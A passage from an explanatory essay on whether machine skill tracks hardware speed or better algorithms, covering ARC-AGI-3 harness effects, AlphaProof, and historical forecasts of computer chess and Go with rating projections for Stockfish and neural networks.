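With the Standard harness, longer reasoning helped a lot from the low setting upwards, but the gains shrank near the highest settings. It also made the whole test cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. With the other harness, reasoning effort hardly mattered, since even the lowest score was almost 97%.

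OpenAI had identified the reason in July, while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. In long games it also lost the oldest part of the record. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth.

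The difference between Astra's scores therefore came from software. Both harnesses ran the same model, and the higher scores took less computation. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and finished 3.66 times faster. They were faster because they avoided repeating work, much as chess programs do with hash tables. Faster chips would have shortened the Standard runs without changing the score.

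The harness does not explain the progress from one model to the next, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A brute-force search would have used far more, because every action the player tries counts toward the total. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game.

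In a third setup, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then added the combat rules and a model of how the guards patrolled. Another program compared the first one's predictions with what happened in the game. Astra had worked out the rules by judgement and then built an exact simulator, which met the first of the conditions that make search useful. This works partly because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize warns that the real world is much messier.

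### Search or better judgement

This evidence may mean that search works wherever a computer can check the answer. AlphaProof kept solving more problems as it got more computation, and poker programs played better when they could analyze a hand during the game. If so, chess and Go were early examples of a general pattern, and faster hardware starts to help in a field once someone finds an efficient way to check its results.

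The other reading is that most of the gain comes from better learned judgement. AlphaProof's final network solved more with 300 simulations than its early versions did with far more simulations. Astra did far better than Sol in the same harness. Nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from one agent answering one prompt. However, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can repeat it.

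The evidence favours the second reading for progress between systems, and the first for what a given system gains from extra time. AlphaProof allows the cleanest comparison because the checker stayed the same while the network improved. Language models are harder to judge because nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much of a model's three hours of reasoning is search. The model may try many approaches and abandon most of them, which is a kind of search even without a separate program to run it, as in the board-game models that learned to write out their own search trees.

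The two readings also overlap, because machines can use a checker to learn as well as to search. AlphaProof trained on proofs that Lean had confirmed, just as AlphaZero learned from the results of finished games. When checking is slow or unreliable, a machine has less to learn from and gains less from extra attempts. Hubert and colleagues see this difficulty in research mathematics, which involves building new theories as well as solving problems. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a new concept is interesting.

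## What can hardware trends predict about machine skill?

Forecasting machine skill from hardware requires estimating how often computers will double in speed and how much skill each doubling will add. Forecasters usually know the first much better than the second. Several have predicted when machines would beat the best humans at chess and Go, so their assumptions can be checked against what happened.

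### Simon's ten years

In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length. Simon based his argument on the pace of research on heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, rather than on faster hardware. He said that programmers could already give intuition, insight and learning to "any large high-speed computer".

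Near the end of the ten years in Simon's forecast, the best program played like an average tournament player, with a rating of about 1500. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after Simon's speech. *Computer Chess History*, the foreword to a book on computer chess, attributes the failed forecast to the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it. That explains why Simon's approach was slow, but Deep Blue won without modelling human thought closely. Simon was also wrong to think the computers of 1957 were fast enough. Even Stockfish 8, released in 2016, needed 68 million instructions a second to play at Kasparov's level, far more than any computer of the 1950s could run.

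A forecast based on hardware might have come closer to the year a machine beat the world chess champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, though without a good source for the figure. A champion was about 2,000 points better. If each doubling of speed adds 100 points, as Newborn suggested, closing the gap takes 20 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that gives 1997, the year Deep Blue won. At 50 points per doubling, the same calculation gives 2037. Nobody in 1957 knew how many points each doubling would add or how often speed would double, and better software also contributed to the gains, so the 1997 date is right partly by luck.

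When William Rapaport, a computer scientist, asked Simon for the source of the forecast, Simon answered that he considered his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

### A rating of 3400 by 1992

The builders of Deep Thought relied on hardware. Murray Campbell told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that technology made extra speed an easy way to progress, while adding chess knowledge was harder. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) projected that their next machine would be rated 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought that, with other improvements, it might beat him as soon as 1992.

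The projected gain of 800 points is based on search speed. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second, and the new machine would search a billion, about 1,333 times as many. At an effective branching factor of six, that speedup would let it search about four plies deeper (log 1,333 / log 6 ≈ 4). Programs in the 1970s had gained about 200 points for each extra ply, so four plies would add about 800 points.

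Pierre Nolot, who commented on the French translation of the Deep Thought team's *Scientific American* article, noticed that a machine rated 3400 would win almost every game of a match against Kasparov, and asked why the team wrote only of a serious challenge. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, passed this on to an internet newsgroup, where Hsu replied that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English article made the team's reservations fairly obvious. Kasparov thought that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but not him or Karpov, because the best players could prepare for its weaknesses.

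Deep Blue arrived late and ran at no more than a fifth of the planned speed. According to Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, full-scale work on the new chip began only in 1992, and the first version appeared in 1995. The projection can be corrected for Deep Blue's actual speeds by applying the same 200 points per ply.

| Match | Speed compared with Deep Thought | Projected lead over Kasparov | Projected score in six games | Actual score |
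|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 133 times | 246 points | 4.8 | 2 |
| 1997 | 267 times | 324 points | 5.2 | 3.5 |

By the projection, Deep Blue should have scored about 10 points over the twelve games, but it scored 5.5. Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall that large, especially since the designers had also added chess knowledge that the projection left out. The team was right that a much faster machine could reach the champion's level, but it wrongly assumed that each extra ply would keep adding 200 rating points at greater depths and against the strongest human.

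A more cautious projection, also based on Deep Thought, was more accurate. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, assumed that each doubling of speed adds only about 40 points above a rating of 2500. He estimated that a machine with 1,000 processors, searching 3.75 billion positions a second, would be rated near 3000, but warned that its style would be unbalanced and that it might struggle with the deep positional play of the best humans. Deep Blue was 400 times as fast as the starting speed Robinson assumed for Deep Thought, a gain of 8.6 doublings. At 40 points per doubling from 2500, its projected rating is about 2850, almost exactly Kasparov's peak.

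A gain of 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling of speed, so Robinson's assumption and the Deep Thought team's differ by less than a factor of two. Over ten doublings, that difference is enough to separate a close match from a one-sided one.

### Moravec's brain in instructions per second

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to predict machine skill by estimating how much computation the human brain does and asking when computers would match it, rather than by measuring gains per doubling. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions a second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for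 the whole brain.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. By that estimate, chess machines reached champion level with about a thirtieth of the brain's power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, and concluded that the result supported his estimate.

Moravec's check could hardly have failed, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain, so Moravec could choose the value that fitted. That value also depends on the chess program, so the comparison reflects the software of 1997 more than it reflects brains. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, and Moravec's figure for the brain is about 1.5 million times higher. By the same reasoning, Kasparov would have used his brain about 50,000 times less efficiently than Moravec supposed.

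Moravec's hardware forecast has held up better. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also from 1998, he expected cheap machines to have the required computing power in the 2020s. A top consumer graphics card now does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which matches his figure if each operation counts as an instruction. This match doesn't show which skills such a machine will have, since the same card can run a strong Go program or a weak one.

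### Go forecasts of a hundred years, ten and four

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the *Times* wrote that it might take a computer a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go, but it took less than twenty. Wei reproduces the *Times* passage in *Notch one more for computers*.

Years later, a simple calculation from hardware still gave almost the same answer. *The New Chess World Champion*, a blog post written nearly 18 years after Deep Blue's win, describes László Mérő's measure of a game's depth. Depth is the number of steps in skill from a typical adult beginner to the world champion, where a player one step higher scores 75% against the player below. In chess, one step is about 200 rating points. Chess has a depth of 11, shogi 14 and Go 25.

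Programs at the time were close to 3400 on the chess scale, 14 steps above a beginner at 600, and humans were barely ahead of them in shogi. Go had 11 more steps. At nine years a step, roughly the pace of chess programs since Deep Blue, programs would have needed another 99 years to catch up with Go players. The post rejected this estimate because progress in chess had included sudden jumps from better algorithms. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol little more than a year after the post.

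The most quoted of the later forecasts came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. He told *Wired* in 2014 that a machine would need about another ten years to beat the professionals. His estimate fitted the recent record, since programs had needed a four-stone handicap against professionals since 2012 and had not improved on that. It failed because DeepMind combined learned judgement, a team of 15 to 20 people and far more hardware than any earlier Go program had used.

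Other experts were less surprised. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage recalls asking Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. In early 2015 Bowling said it would take five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita made the most accurate forecast, which was off by one year. In 2011 he extended the trend in Go programs' strength and expected them to pass humans in four years.

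The trend was clear in the ranks of a single program, Zen. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* lists it at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. At one dan a year, Zen would have reached 9 dan in 2016. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, treats an amateur 9 dan as equal to the highest professional rank. Zen did not keep improving that fast, but the date was still right for computer Go because neural networks arrived when Monte Carlo programs were slowing down.

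On the eve of the match with Lee, Brundage forecast that AlphaGo would be rated about 3,500, close to Lee, if it had five minutes to think per move. He assumed that it would keep gaining from extra computation at the rate DeepMind had measured. A rough calculation from those measurements gives a similar answer. AlphaGo was rated about 3,140 with 176 GPUs and five seconds per move, and each doubling of GPUs had added about 56 points. Five minutes is 60 times as long, or 5.9 doublings, which at the same rate would add about 330 points and bring the rating to about 3,470. Jonathan Schaeffer and the Go programmer David Fotland still expected Lee to win, according to Scientific American. Lee lost, but DeepMind had also improved the program since the measurements, so the result does not show that extra thinking time alone would have been enough.

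### Which kind of hardware progress matters

"Faster hardware" can mean a faster processor core, more cores, more computation per dollar or per watt, or a bigger cluster. A program may benefit from one of these and not another.

An alpha-beta engine depends mostly on the speed of each core, because what it searches next depends on what it has just found. Extra cores help, but some of their work is wasted. By the time of *The New Chess World Champion*, hardware makers were adding cores more than speeding up each one, and chess programs ran only about 60% to 65% faster for every doubling of cores. An engine like Stockfish has little use for graphics processors, which are best at doing the same operation on many numbers at once.

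A large neural network consists mostly of operations of that kind, so it gains directly from better graphics processors and TPUs. Performance per dollar determines how much training a given budget buys. Performance per watt determines how many chips a data centre's power supply can run and how good a network can be on a phone. An owner can also expand a cluster by spending more, without any improvement in the chips. DeepMind increased AlphaGo's computing power this way when it moved from 8 GPUs to 176. This growth can be much faster than progress in chips, but it stops when the owner can't spend more.

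### A ten-year projection for a chess engine

Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became eight times as fast at running Stockfish, by Hippke's measurements. That is three doublings in eight years, or 3.75 per decade. If speed doubled every two years, the usual form of Moore's law, there would be five doublings per decade. If makers doubled the number of cores every two years without making each core faster, a chess program would run 10 to 12 times faster after ten years, or about 3.5 doublings.

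Stockfish's games at one minute a side suggest a high figure of about 75 points per doubling. *The New Chess World Champion* gives a low figure, reporting that people had once thought a doubling was worth 50 points but that the estimate was closer to 30 by the time of the post.

| Doublings in ten years | At 30 points each | At 75 points each |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 113 | 281 |
| 5 | 150 | 375 |

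These totals are probably too high, because gains shrink as the search grows. If each doubling adds 86% as much as the one before, as in the Komodo matches, the range becomes about 90 to 280 points. A program running on a computer bought in 2036 should then score between 63% and 84% against the same program on a computer bought today.

Hippke's measurements imply 63 points per doubling for Stockfish 3, which is between the two rates.

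The projection could be wrong for several reasons. The 30 and 75 points come from matches between programs, and a human or a very different program might gain or lose more from the same change. If the games start from balanced openings, nearly all may be draws, and the gain could fall below 90 points however fast the computer is. A new search method could raise the gain per doubling, as happened in Go. Chips might also improve faster or slower than they did between 2013 and 2021.

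Programs might reach a ceiling too, although past estimates of it have been unreliable. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) cited research by Regan that put the highest possible rating at about 3600. Stockfish was then at about 3400 and the best programs were gaining about 50 points a year, which seemed to leave only a few more years of growth. Stockfish has since gained 348 points in one-minute games on the Computer Chess Index, between versions 8 and 18. If the two scales agree, it is now about 150 points above the estimated limit.

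The estimates change because they depend on very rare events. *The New Chess World Champion* calculates that if a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against a program, the program's rating cannot exceed 3600. If the human draws only one in 500, the limit is 4000. Nobody has played enough of these games to know which limit is closer to the truth.

The same forecast for a neural network has to account for spending as well as hardware. In Jones's experiments with Hex, each doubling of training computation added about 150 points. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, a developer with a fixed budget gets five doublings in ten years, or 750 points. A developer who also spends ten times as much gets another 500. These figures apply only to Hex, and only short of perfect play, but they show that a forecast for neural networks depends heavily on how much companies will be willing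 to spend, which hardware trends can't predict.

### Software moves faster than the chips

The projection assumes that the program stays the same, but today's version of Stockfish will be out of use by 2036. The gain from better software can also be measured in doublings, by counting how many times an old version's thinking time must be doubled before it plays as well as a new one.

| Improvement | Equivalent speed-up | Time taken | Time per doubling |
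|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processors, 2013 to 2021 | 8 times | 8 years | 32 months |
| Stockfish 3 to 13, fast games | 32 times | 8 years | 19 months |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, 10-second games | 6 times | 3 years | 14 months |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, 60-second games | 16 times | 3 years | 9 months |

In each comparison, software improved faster than hardware, but the estimates for software range from 9 to 19 months per doubling. Neural networks have made larger jumps, such as KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computation, which equals more than five doublings from one project. These figures vary too much for an average to be a safe basis for a forecast.

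A forecast that leaves out software can still look accurate. *The New Chess World Champion* counted nine hardware doublings since Deep Blue at 50 rating points each. Adding those 450 points to Kasparov's rating gives about 3300, the level of the best programs at the time. But at the post's newer figure of 30 points per doubling, hardware would have supplied only 270 of those points, and the rest must have come from better programs, according to the post.

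### Do ideas wait for hardware?

Moravec held that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about his paper, he argued that Newell and Simon had made a giant mistake by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and a huge store of knowledge. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he added that superhumanly large searches can sometimes substitute for these deeper processes, and gave Deep Blue as an example.

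The economist Robin Hanson asked which computers the argument was about. He pointed out that if progress depended on what the typical researcher had on his desk, buying supercomputers for a few researchers and firing the rest would greatly speed it up. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks rejected the link between speed and intelligence more broadly. In *Danger Ahead With AI*, Wilks (2019) argued that recognising patterns requires a large memory and an efficient way to retrieve things from it. He found it hard to connect raw speed with any advance in a program's intelligence, since anyone can get more speed by running machines in parallel.

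Chess fits Moravec's view fairly well, since chess programs' ratings rose without the large jumps that AI Impacts looked for. Programmers already had a method that could play better on faster hardware, and they kept improving it.

Computer Go from 2000 to 2006 fits Wilks's view. Processors kept doubling in power every two years, an increase of about eightfold over the period, but this had little effect on the strength of Go programs, according to computer-go.info. Then Monte Carlo tree search made extra processors useful again. Someone who measured in 2005 how much doubling processing power improved Go programs would have found almost no effect, and could not have calculated from hardware how much a doubling would help in 2008.

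AlphaGo's strength is harder to credit to either hardware or algorithms. Brundage estimates that with one GPU it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. With 280 GPUs it reached professional level. He thinks the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program ten or twenty years earlier. This suggests that the algorithms and the hardware were each of limited use alone. It also suggests why they arrived together, since few people would have worked on large neural networks for Go when no computer could run them fast enough to win.

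If faster hardware makes more ideas worth trying, progress may follow the hardware trend over decades even though nobody can predict the individual ideas. That would reconcile Moravec's long-run pattern with the six years in which Go programs gained almost nothing from faster chips. It also helps explain why Yamashita's forecast came closer than forecasts based on processor speed or a personal sense of the game's difficulty. He extended the record of playing strength, which already included the effects of ideas, hardware and effort. But his success is a single case, and the same method would have predicted a later date if applied in 2014, when playing strength had levelled off.
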